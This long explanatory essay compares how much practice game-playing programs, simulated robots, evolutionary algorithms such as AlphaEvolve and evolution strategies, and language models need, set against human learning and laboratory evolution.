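DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and played random moves at first. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, taking about 0.4 seconds a move. At 150 moves a game, each game would last a minute, and all of them played one after another would take about nine years. Before each move, the program searched ahead with 1,600 simulated continuations. Its neural network then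 learned to predict the winner and the moves the search selected. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so the network had something better to imitate at each position and learned much more from a game than it would have from the result alone.

After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after three days it won a match between them by 100 games to 0. A professional who played three games a day for 40 years would play about 44,000 games, less than 1% of AlphaGo Zero's total. Human beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Its skill was narrow. Its successor AlphaZero used the same design to learn Go, chess and shogi, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement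 learning in games, points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map for about 45 minutes. OpenAI (2019) reported that its program, OpenAI Five, had played about 45,000 years of the game in ten months. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that training took only 180 days of that period, which matches OpenAI's average of 250 years a day. The games ran at about half real speed because this let the machines run slightly more than twice as many at once. At that speed, playing 250 years a day would require about 180,000 simultaneous games.

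According to The Verge Today, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours of practice to become a professional. OpenAI Five had 20,000 to 33,000 times as much. Its training took about 6.7e22 FLOP by Berner and colleagues' count, which is less than a tenth of the lifetime anchor. The network was far smaller than a brain and compensated with far more practice.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, but in a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 playable characters and without some items. OpenAI tried training it with up to 25 characters, but its play with the added characters did not reach professional level in time. When OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

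AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, needed much less play, perhaps because it started by learning to imitate human games, nearly a million of them according to Scientific American. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues then trained it in a league of opponents, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the main players (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). In Rock Paper Shotgun's interview *We spoke to Google about their AI*, Vinyals estimated the practice at roughly 200 human years. In a simplified test, a version trained without any human data got a skill rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 418 for the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. A new strategy in StarCraft can take thousands of correct steps before it works, so random exploration almost never finds one.

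The final version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players. But it played anonymously, against opponents who couldn't study it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation doesn't measure how easily people could learn to exploit it. HotHardware's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* estimated that between 50 and 100 people could still beat it.

### What a simulator gets wrong

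For Go, a program that applies the rules correctly is a perfect simulator, and OpenAI Five trained in the same software that people play. A simulated robot only approximates a real one. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the researchers' earlier simulator of a five-fingered hand, the last two joints of each finger bent by about the same amount, whereas on the real hand, as on a human one, the joint nearer the palm bends first. The cube was also hard to model, because its pieces rub against one another, flex slightly and snap into line when a face is almost straight. The researchers added a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger and adjusted them until the joints moved more like the real ones, which improved performance significantly.

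Trial and error can make the effects of a simulator's errors worse. If the simulator wrongly allows a movement that would fail in reality, a policy that happens to use that movement still gets the reward, and training reinforces the movement.

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means training in many versions of the simulator with different physics. Nobody knows how slippery the real floor will be, so Rudin and colleagues gave each robot a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25. They also added sensor noise, based on measurements from the real robot, and pushed the robots every ten seconds. A gait that works at only one friction value scores badly on average, so training favours gaits that work across the whole range, and these will probably work on the real floor too. Akkaya and colleagues widened the variation automatically as the policy improved. Their network had a memory,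 and they found signs that it used its first moments with a cube to infer how that particular hand and cube behaved.

Randomisation makes the task harder, so learning takes more practice, and it helps only with errors that the chosen variations cover. The real ANYmal's laser-scanned map of the ground was worse than the simulated one, so Rudin and colleagues had to limit the robot's speed to 0.6 metres per second, compared with 0.75 in the simulated tests.

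Engineers find such problems by trying the policy on hardware, then correct the simulator and train again. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) tried to shorten this cycle in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. By reusing simulated data that most methods discard, they needed only 15 minutes on one graphics card to train two-legged robots to walk on rough ground despite frequent pushes. Suppose training previously took 12 hours, and the physical test and simulator repairs take another four. Cutting training to 15 minutes makes it 48 times faster, but shortens the whole cycle only from 16 hours to a little over four.

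### How well the skills transfer

Walking learned in a simulator now transfers fairly reliably to physical robots. Results for handling objects vary much more, partly because contact is difficult to simulate and partly because the robot has to find the objects with a camera.

*DexSim2Real* (2026) measured the gap between simulated and real performance. With ordinary randomisation, a policy stacked objects successfully in 88.5% of simulated attempts but only 58.3% of real ones. When a large pretrained model helped to tune the randomisation, the rates rose to 93.1% and 85.7%. *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026) reported better results on a narrower set of tasks. Its policy learned only where to touch an object and how to move it, while a conventional controller handled the contact. With most objects, it succeeded in 100% of pushing attempts, and it succeeded in 88% of attempts when it had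 to use the surroundings to reposition an object. A single policy trained to do everything succeeded in 35%.

By contrast, *AffordSim* (2026) tested five methods trained only on simulated data on a real robot arm, with ten attempts at each of four tasks. The best method succeeded 25% of the time on average, and only 10% of the time at hanging a mug on a rack. The methods ranked in about the same order as in simulation, so the main problem was probably the difficulty of the tasks rather than the simulator.

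Success in simulation doesn't always predict success in reality, though. *FetchMan* (2026) trained a humanoid robot in simulation to walk to an object and pick it up, and the robot succeeded in 73.3% of attempts on real hardware. Replacing the part of the network that processes camera images lowered the success rate from 67% to 42% in simulation, and to zero on the real robot.

*Zero-HLM* (2026) compared real and simulated demonstrations for training humanoid robots on tasks that combine walking and handling objects. Robots trained on 100 real demonstrations per task succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 43.3% for 100 simulated demonstrations and 66.7% for 800. When the researchers moved the robot's starting point or changed the objects, the success rate was 23% after training on the real demonstrations and 69% after training on the larger simulated set. This second comparison is uneven,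 because the simulated set had eight times as many demonstrations and covered more situations. But it fairly reflects the choice a developer faces, since computers can generate hundreds more demonstrations without anyone touching a robot.

A robot can also reuse plans learned in simulation. In *Skill2Real* (2026), a pretrained model that handles both images and text learned manipulation skills in simulation and stored them as computer code. Using these skills on a real arm raised the model's average task completion across four tasks from 27.5% to 78.75%, with no further learning. This works because an instruction like "grasp the handle before lifting" still applies even if the simulated friction is wrong.

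### Learning the simulator itself

Engineers can train a neural network to replace part of a hand-written simulator. ANYmal's motors contain springs and are difficult to describe with equations, so Rudin and colleagues used a neural network to calculate the force each motor would produce. A learned world model extends this idea to the whole scene. It is a network trained on recordings to predict what a robot or a camera will observe after each action, and a policy can then practise using those predictions.

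A model learned from recordings could help most where nobody knows how to write the physics, as with cloth, food or other people. But the recordings have to be made in the physical world in real time, and the model will probably be least reliable for actions they don't contain. Errors also accumulate, because each prediction starts from the last one. If each step has a 99% chance of being close enough to the truth, a run of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of staying accurate throughout. At ANYmal's 50 steps per second, 100 steps is two seconds. Practising in short bursts that begin from real recordings limits how far errors build up, but it also makes it harder to learn actions whose benefits come much later.

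### Practice at the world's own pace

Developers can run a simulator faster than real time, but they can't speed up the physical world. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review, says that learning a stable gait usually takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation on a real robot. That seems high for the movement alone, because 30 million steps at 50 a second take only about a week. Falls, repairs and having someone stand the robot up again could easily stretch that to months.

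A better algorithm can reduce the amount of practice. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught a small four-legged robot to walk directly on hardware, with a method designed to need few trials. The other option is to use more robots. Suppose an arm needs 1,000 updates, each based on 1,000 attempts that last ten seconds. If $R$ is the number of updates, $N$ the number of attempts per update, $m$ the number of arms and $d$ the length of an attempt, the practice takes

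$$R \times \frac{N}{m} \times d \qquad \text{for } m \le N$$

If a robot arm needed 1,000 updates to learn a task, and each update used 1,000 ten-second attempts, one arm would need 116 days. A thousand arms working in parallel would need 2.8 hours. A million arms would be no faster, because every update has to wait for at least one complete attempt. If each attempt lasted eight hours instead of ten seconds, the minimum would be 333 days.

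Collecting driving data in parallel is useful because a fleet meets rare events far more often than a single car does. Suppose a child runs into the road in front of a car once in every million hours of driving. One car driven ten hours a day would meet this about once in 270 years, but a fleet of 100,000 such cars would record it about once a day. A fleet can therefore learn from cases that most human drivers never see.

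The fleet still needs far more driving than a person does. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He claims that Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving systems have needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more data, even if the teenager's previous 16 years count as training. Those years contain roughly 90,000 waking hours, which implies 90 million to 900 million hours of driving data. The ratio is only a rough guide, because he gives no figures for either company and an hour of childhood is hardly comparable to an hour of recorded driving. The same 100,000 cars would collect 90 million hours in three months and 900 million in two and a half years. Parallel collection can therefore make up for very poor sample efficiency as long as each piece of experience is short.

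Adding patients can shorten some of the waiting in clinical trials, but not all of it. Suppose researchers need to see 400 heart attacks to tell whether a drug prevents them, and 2% of the patients have one each year. The trial takes two years with 10,000 patients and one year with 20,000. But a trial to find out whether the drug causes cancer after ten years of use takes ten years with any number of patients. If researchers need the results of each ten-year trial to choose the next drug to test, three rounds take thirty years.

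A learner can sometimes learn from a trial before it ends. A game of Dota took OpenAI's machines up to two hours, so updating only after complete games would have allowed about 2,200 updates in 180 days. Instead, Berner and colleagues sent pieces of unfinished games to the learner about once a minute. Until a game ended, the learner used partial credit for things like collecting resources, and a running estimate of how the game was going, in place of the result. This let the program update about every two seconds, or several million times in total. Doctors do something similar when they judge a heart drug by its effect on blood pressure in the first month. This saves years if blood pressure is a good guide to heart attacks, but if it isn't, they quickly reach the wrong conclusion about the drug.

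### How much can move into a computer?

OpenAI was fairly optimistic in 2019. It conceded that reinforcement learning needs massive amounts of experience, "which can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment." But it thought this might matter less than it seemed, because it had already trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block and then used the result on a real hand. Berner and colleagues suggested that their methods could solve any two-team contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, if developers could simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The humanoid results of 2025 and 2026 support this optimism about robots, at least for walking and simple handling.

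Many office tasks need no physical simulator. A computer can run a program against its tests or check a formal proof in seconds, and the check is the same in training as in use, so there is no gap between simulation and reality. Patel, who is sceptical about how efficiently models learn, accepts that such training can be worth a lot of money. A company pays for the training once and then uses the result in billions of sessions, so it can afford training that would be far too wasteful for a person. He takes the growing revenue of AI companies as evidence that this already works for common tasks.

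His doubts concern everything uncommon. Before reinforcement learning can work on a new skill, developers have to pay experts in the field to write examples and scoring rules. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice. Many jobs also involve new problems every day, which nobody can turn into training tasks beforehand. He makes a similar point about robots. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, so the machines are physically capable of useful work. But millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for them to do complex, open-ended tasks by themselves.

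Developers can move a lot of practice into computers, and better simulators and cheaper checks will probably let them move more. But a simulator can teach only what follows from the rules or data its makers put into it. Everything about how to play Go well follows from its rules, so AlphaGo Zero could find strategies by computation alone that people had not found in thousands of years. No existing simulator has the rules or data to work out what an untested drug does to a human liver over ten years. The same limit applies to software. Tests can show in seconds that a program runs correctly, but developers have to wait a year to find out whether customers will still be using it then.

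## Evolution run inside computers

A simulator can hold a whole population as easily as a single robot, so programmers can also run evolution on a computer. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, which may be designs, programs or sets of network weights. It scores each candidate, replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones that have small random changes, and repeats the process. The score corresponds to fitness, the random changes to mutations, and each round to a generation.

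Generations can be very short. If scoring takes one second and every candidate has its own processor, a population goes through 86,400 generations a day. The same number of human generations, at 25 years each, would take over two million years. It is therefore easy to make evolution run fast, but harder to get anything complicated to evolve.

### Digital organisms

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes experiments with Avida, a program in which short pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each digital organism's genome is a string of instructions, drawn from 26 kinds. The first organism had 50 instructions, 15 for copying itself and 35 that did nothing. Each run started with 3,600 copies of this organism, which filled the available space, so every offspring replaced an existing organism.

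Organisms earned extra processing time by performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which outputs a 0 where both digits are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. Performing EQU requires combining at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. The simplest functions doubled an organism's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Each run lasted 15,873 generations at the first organism's rate of copying.

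| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

No particular simpler function was essential, but EQU never appeared when none of them was rewarded. Populations rewarded only for EQU tested 21.5 million genotypes on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded, because their genomes stayed smaller and copied faster. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions, so nearly doubling the number of trials made no practical difference without rewards for simpler functions.

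In one population that the researchers traced in full, the lineage that led to EQU changed 111 times before it could perform the function, and 18 of those changes reduced fitness. The last change before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism with EQU, the organism lost EQU. An algorithm that immediately discarded every candidate worse than its parent would have missed this route.

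Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a good answer about biology, but it is less encouraging for anyone who wants to evolve intelligence on a computer. The researchers could list the simpler functions and reward each one according to its difficulty, but nobody has such a list for general intelligence.

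### Evolution strategies

Avida keeps many lineages alive side by side. Evolution strategies (ES), a family of methods from the 1970s, work differently in the form that is now common for neural networks, because they merge each generation into a single parent:

1. Make many copies of a network and add small random noise to the weights of each copy.
2. Let each copy attempt the task and record its score.
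3. Average the noise from all the copies, weighting it by their scores, and move the original weights in that direction.
4. Start again from the new weights.

In symbols, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ for the step size and $n$ for the number of copies. Copy $i$ has noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ added to its weights and gets the score $F_i$.

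In the one-weight network from the first section, for example, the weight is 1 and the squared error is 16. A copy with a weight of 1.1 has an error of 14.44, and a copy with a weight of 0.9 has an error of 17.64, so their scores are −14.44 and −17.64. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula gives a slope of (17.64 − 14.44)/0.2, or 16. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8, as it did with the true gradient. ES therefore estimates a gradient from scores alone, and in that respect it is closer to ordinary training than to natural selection.

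Salimans, Ho and colleagues found a way to spread evolution strategies (ES) over many machines with almost no communication (*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Computers produce random noise from a starting number called a seed. If all the machines know each other's seeds, each can reconstruct the noise that the others used, so it needs to receive only their scores. With ES running on a thousand copies of K2-Horizon's largest model, each copy would need to receive about a thousand numbers for every update, compared with about 750 billion in ordinary data parallelism.

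On one machine with 18 processor cores, ES took about 11 hours to teach a simulated humanoid to walk. On 80 such machines it took 10 minutes, so the speed rose almost in proportion to the number of cores. Salimans and colleagues also trained networks on 51 Atari video games for about an hour each, using 720 processors. On 23 of the games, these networks beat the published results of an RL method that had trained for a day, and on the other 28 they did worse.

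ES saved time, but it needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match the RL method's final performance on most Atari games. Skipping the gradient calculation partly offset this by cutting the computation per episode by about two thirds. ES also has an advantage in long tasks. An RL agent usually explores by varying its actions at every step, so the noise in its gradient estimate grows with the number of steps. ES avoids this because each copy gets its random changes once, before it starts.

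### Evolving a language model

Large language models look like poor candidates for ES because they have so many weights. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how inaccurate the estimated gradient is when the score changes roughly in a straight line near the current weights. For a grid of weights with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and $N$ independent random directions, the expected squared error, as a multiple of the true gradient's squared length, is

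$$\frac{mn + 1}{N}$$

A grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. With 30 directions, the squared error is about 560,000 times the squared length of the gradient. Even with a million directions, the squared error would be about 17 times the squared length of the gradient.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with up to eight billion weights using only 30 copies per generation. The main task was Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 53 from 2, 3, 7 and 10. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a model with seven billion weights from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 55.1%. Evolution strategies usually needed less than a fifth as many scored examples to reach the same accuracy as reinforcement learning.

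This is probably because, as mentioned earlier, score-only methods need far fewer trials when the loss curves strongly in only a few directions. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the loss has this shape in fine-tuning.

The advantage over RL is much less certain. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the same ES code on two of the same models and compared it with GRPO, an RL method that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

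| Model and study | ES accuracy on Countdown | GRPO accuracy on Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For the Llama model, ES did about equally well in both studies, but GRPO did far better in the second. Much of ES's original advantage therefore probably came from weak RL runs, even though Qiu and colleagues had searched for good RL settings for each model. Abdi and colleagues also tested three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO beat ES in seven of their eight comparisons, mostly by a few percentage points.

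Abdi and colleagues found a more serious problem when they continued training the Qwen model on Countdown with ES. After about 200 updates, its Countdown score had nearly stopped improving, but its accuracy on an older test of common-sense reasoning kept falling, eventually by about 10%. The model trained with GRPO stayed stable. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. This would be expected if most of each ES update is noise, because weight changes that don't affect Countdown may affect other tasks. They measured forgetting on only one older test and used only 30 copies, and they expect larger populations to make the results less variable.

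Much larger populations are now practical. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that generates noise from far fewer random numbers. Instead of drawing 16.8 million random numbers for a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it can draw one random column and one random row, 8,192 numbers in all, and multiply them together. The copies can then share most of their computation, which made training billion-parameter models over a hundred times faster at large population sizes. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that this shortcut increases the squared error for such a grid by only 0.098%.

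Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies (ES) to train a small language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576 on a single graphics card. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a small transformer trained with gradients on batches of the same size. But the largest ES run used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison also favours ES somewhat, because the gradient-trained model used plain gradient descent instead of the usual Adam. ES can learn more from a fixed amount of text, but the extra computation would be hard to justify for a large model today.

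ES looks more competitive in fine-tuning. On Countdown, EGGROLL brought a model with 1.5 billion weights to 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO given the same hardware and time. The model was recurrent, a type that uses little memory, so EGGROLL could run many copies at once. On ordinary transformers, the two methods performed about equally well.

Kaya and Hashemi further reduced the computation the method needs. EGGROLL tests each random change twice, once by adding it to the weights and once by subtracting it. Their version tests each change once and compares the score with the average of the other copies, so the same computation covers twice as many changes. It did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 comparisons with equal training time, on models with up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none. On one set of school mathematics problems, the gain for a model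 with eight billion weights was 14.1 percentage points.

### When a language model proposes the mutations

Random mutations don't depend on why the current candidate falls short. Turing hoped that an experimenter who could trace a weakness to its cause would think of a better change. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May, uses language models to propose such changes. The user describes a problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator that runs programs and scores the results. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some of the better programs found so far and asks for changes. It then runs the new programs and, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, returns only the best correct ones to its database. It also keeps some variety among them, for example by evolving several groups separately, so that one early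 success doesn't take over the whole population.

The best-known result is a method for multiplying two grids of four rows and four columns. The obvious method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found how to multiply grids of two rows and two columns with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice handles the larger grids with 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. It evolved a program that used gradients to search for such methods, rather than evolving the 48 steps directly. The successful version took 15 mutations, which changed the program's optimiser, starting weights and loss function, among other things.

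VentureBeat reports that AlphaEvolve improved the best known results for 14 matrix multiplication problems. On a wider set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

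A proposal from a language model takes far more computation than a random mutation. Suppose writing a proposal takes 2e15 FLOP, like each attempt in the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, and running the resulting program takes 1e10. With the computation needed to write one proposal, a blind algorithm could test 200,000 random changes. If a single small change often brings an improvement, as in OneMax, blind mutation may be more efficient. But if an improvement needs ten particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, random edits find it on average once in 1e50 attempts. Even if 1e20 different edits would do equally well, the chance is still only one in 1e30 per attempt. A language model can make such a change because it was trained on a great deal of code and mathematics that people wrote.

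### How new was the 48?

People often describe AlphaEvolve's result as the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years, but that is true only for a particular version of the problem. Shmuel Winograd published a way to multiply ordinary 4-by-4 grids with 48 multiplications in 1968. His method uses two multiplications for each of the 16 entries of the answer and another 16 for corrections that the entries share:

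$$16 \times 2 + 16 = 48$$

Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970. Both methods assume that $ab = ba$, which is true for numbers but generally not for grids of numbers, so they can't be used recursively, which is the main use of such a method. A recursive program cuts a large grid into 16 blocks, treats each block as one entry, and multiplies the blocks in the same way. AlphaEvolve's method can be used like this. For a grid with 4,096 rows and columns, which needs six levels of recursion, it reduces the number of multiplications from $49^6$ to $48^6$, or by about 12%. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor found a recursive method with 47 multiplications in 2022, but only for binary arithmetic.

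The narrow claim has held up, and other researchers have made the result more general. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) appeared the month after DeepMind's announcement and removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that uses 204 other operations, such as additions, and works in any number system that allows division by two.

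### The need for a scorer

AlphaEvolve can only work on problems where a program, called the evaluator, can judge the answer, and the evaluator has to measure exactly what the user wants. Suppose a mathematician asks for a way to pack as many circles as possible into a square, and the evaluator ignores overlaps smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. Programs that overlap the circles slightly will then win, and evolution will refine these invalid solutions. Specifying the problem correctly can take people a long time, even when the search is fast. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions.

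When DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, researchers outside the company couldn't use it, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. Others soon built open versions, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. With equal budgets, it did better than two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems. These results are fairly good evidence that the approach doesn't depend on something only Google has. By 2026, researchers were using AlphaEvolve to speed up software that computes on encrypted data.

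### Did ESM3 simulate 500 million years?

Hayes and colleagues titled their 2025 paper *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, a much larger claim about compressing evolution. Their model, ESM3, learned from billions of natural proteins by filling in missing parts of their sequences and structures. The researchers used it to design a new green fluorescent protein, the kind that makes some corals and jellyfish glow.

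They began by giving ESM3 the few amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that the glowing part needs, along with some of the structure around them. The model filled in the rest, and the researchers made 88 of its designs in the laboratory. One design, unusually different from known fluorescent proteins, glowed about one-fiftieth as brightly as natural ones. They started a second round from that design and produced esGFP, which is about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins. It differs from the closest known fluorescent protein at 96 of its 229 positions, which makes the two sequences 58% identical.

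The figure of 500 million years comes from comparing natural proteins. Biologists can estimate when two species last shared an ancestor, and the fluorescent proteins of species that separated longer ago tend to differ more. Hayes and colleagues estimated that a difference as large as esGFP's corresponds to more than 500 million years of natural evolution.

The figure therefore measures how different the protein is, not how much evolution the computer carried out. ESM3 simulated no organisms or generations. It learned which sequences are plausible from proteins that evolution had already produced. Natural fluorescent proteins already glowed as they diverged, and many of the differences between them probably accumulated by chance, so evolution didn't need all that time to produce fluorescence. Training the largest version of ESM3 took about 1e24 FLOP. By Cotra's estimate, evolution used that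 much computation in a tenth of a second.

The design is still impressive. If each random change had an 80% chance of leaving the protein working, independently of the others, 96 changes would leave it working about once in two billion attempts. ESM3 needed far fewer laboratory tests because it had learned which changes work together.

### Evolution in the laboratory

Biologists can also speed up evolution without a computer by choosing organisms that reproduce quickly. Richard Lenski, who led the Avida study, started an experiment in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh food, where it grows a hundredfold. That takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, generations. The populations have now passed 80,000 generations, which would take humans two million years. After 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew about 70% faster than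 their ancestor when the two competed. Only one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after about 31,000 generations.

In 2011, Kevin Esvelt, Jacob Carlson and David Liu introduced a faster method called phage-assisted continuous evolution. A virus that infects bacteria carries the gene researchers want to improve, and it can make infectious offspring only if the gene does the required job. Fresh bacteria flow steadily through the vessel, washing out viruses that reproduce too slowly. In one experiment, the method completed about 200 rounds of evolution in eight days, without anyone having to select the best variants.

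The time that the first section's variant with a 1% advantage needs for its 694 generations depends on how long each one lasts:

| Population | Generations per day | Time for 694 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.0001 | 17,000 years |
| Lenski's bacteria | 6.6 | 105 days |
| Viruses in continuous evolution | 25 | 28 days |
| Candidates that a computer scores in one second | 86,400 | 12 minutes |

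All of these gains come from shorter serial steps. They don't help with traits that only a slow-growing animal can have. For example, we can't learn much about how to build a better brain from a virus that reproduces 25 times a day.

### Searching for better ways to learn

Computer evolution might matter most if it could find better learning algorithms, because these would speed up everything people train afterwards. AlphaEvolve has already sped up training on a small scale. Google Cloud reports that it made an important piece of the code behind Google's Gemini models run 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. According to The Decoder, it also sped up another widely used component of language models by up to 32.5% in benchmark tests. Both changes make existing calculations faster, but they don't let a model learn more from the same data.

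Companies also use AI more broadly to design and run experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to estimate these shares, so the exact figures are uncertain. The share of work led by Claude also doesn't directly measure speed. If the 26% took no time and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger if Claude also does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, or smaller if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

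Such gains can sustain themselves only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. If one improvement speeds up research by 10%, and each improvement leads to another half as large, the gains add up to about 20%. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

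## How much language children and language models need

AlphaEvolve's improvements let Google train Gemini slightly faster, but Google still had to train it on as much text as before, far more than any person reads or hears in a lifetime. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put the difference at four or five orders of magnitude. He estimated that a child in a talkative home hears up to about a million words a month, and a child who hears little speech about 100,000. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds roughly ten million words a year. By his figures, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 500 billion tokens. DeepSeek has since trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion.

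| Person | Words heard and read | GPT-3's tokens per word | DeepSeek-V4's tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 83,000 | 5.5 million |
| Five-year-old in a talkative home | 60 million | 8,300 | 550,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who heard little and doesn't read | 30 million | 17,000 | 1.1 million |
| Twenty-year-old who heard a lot and reads a lot | 400 million | 1,250 | 83,000 |

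The ratios count each token as a word. An English token is closer to three quarters of a word, so the ratios should all be about a quarter lower, but this correction is small compared with the differences between the rows. GPT-3 was trained on 1,250 or 83,000 times as much language as a person receives, depending on which person we pick. The gap has grown since Frank wrote, because developers keep adding text while children hear about as much as before.

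On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, using a rate of 2,000 words an hour for everyone. He said frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the human figure and 100 trillion would be 500,000 times, so the gap of nearly a million that he cites corresponds to the top of his range.

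These ratios don't measure sample efficiency, because the person and the model end up with different skills. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry. Nobody knows how much of its 33 trillion tokens it would need just to speak English like a five-year-old. Frank adds that researchers often test models on hard reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help. A fairer way to measure the gap is to train a machine on as much language as a child gets and see what it learns.

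### A child's ration of text

In the BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, teams of researchers each train a language model from scratch on at most 10 million words, or at most 100 million in a larger track. The limits are based on the assumption that children hear two to seven million words a year, according to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). At those rates, a child would take between 17 months and five years to hear 10 million words, and at least 14 years to hear 100 million.

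The text only partly resembles what children hear. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), 39% of the material in the first round was developmentally plausible, such as speech addressed to children, transcribed conversation and children's books. Much of the rest came from sources like Wikipedia.

Several of the tests measure grammar. BLiMP, for example, pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A model passes if it gives a higher probability to "the keys to the cabinet are missing" than to "the keys to the cabinet is missing", so guessing scores 50%. Other tests check whether a model is a good starting point for further training on language tasks, and whether it tends to generalise from grammatical structure or from superficial patterns.

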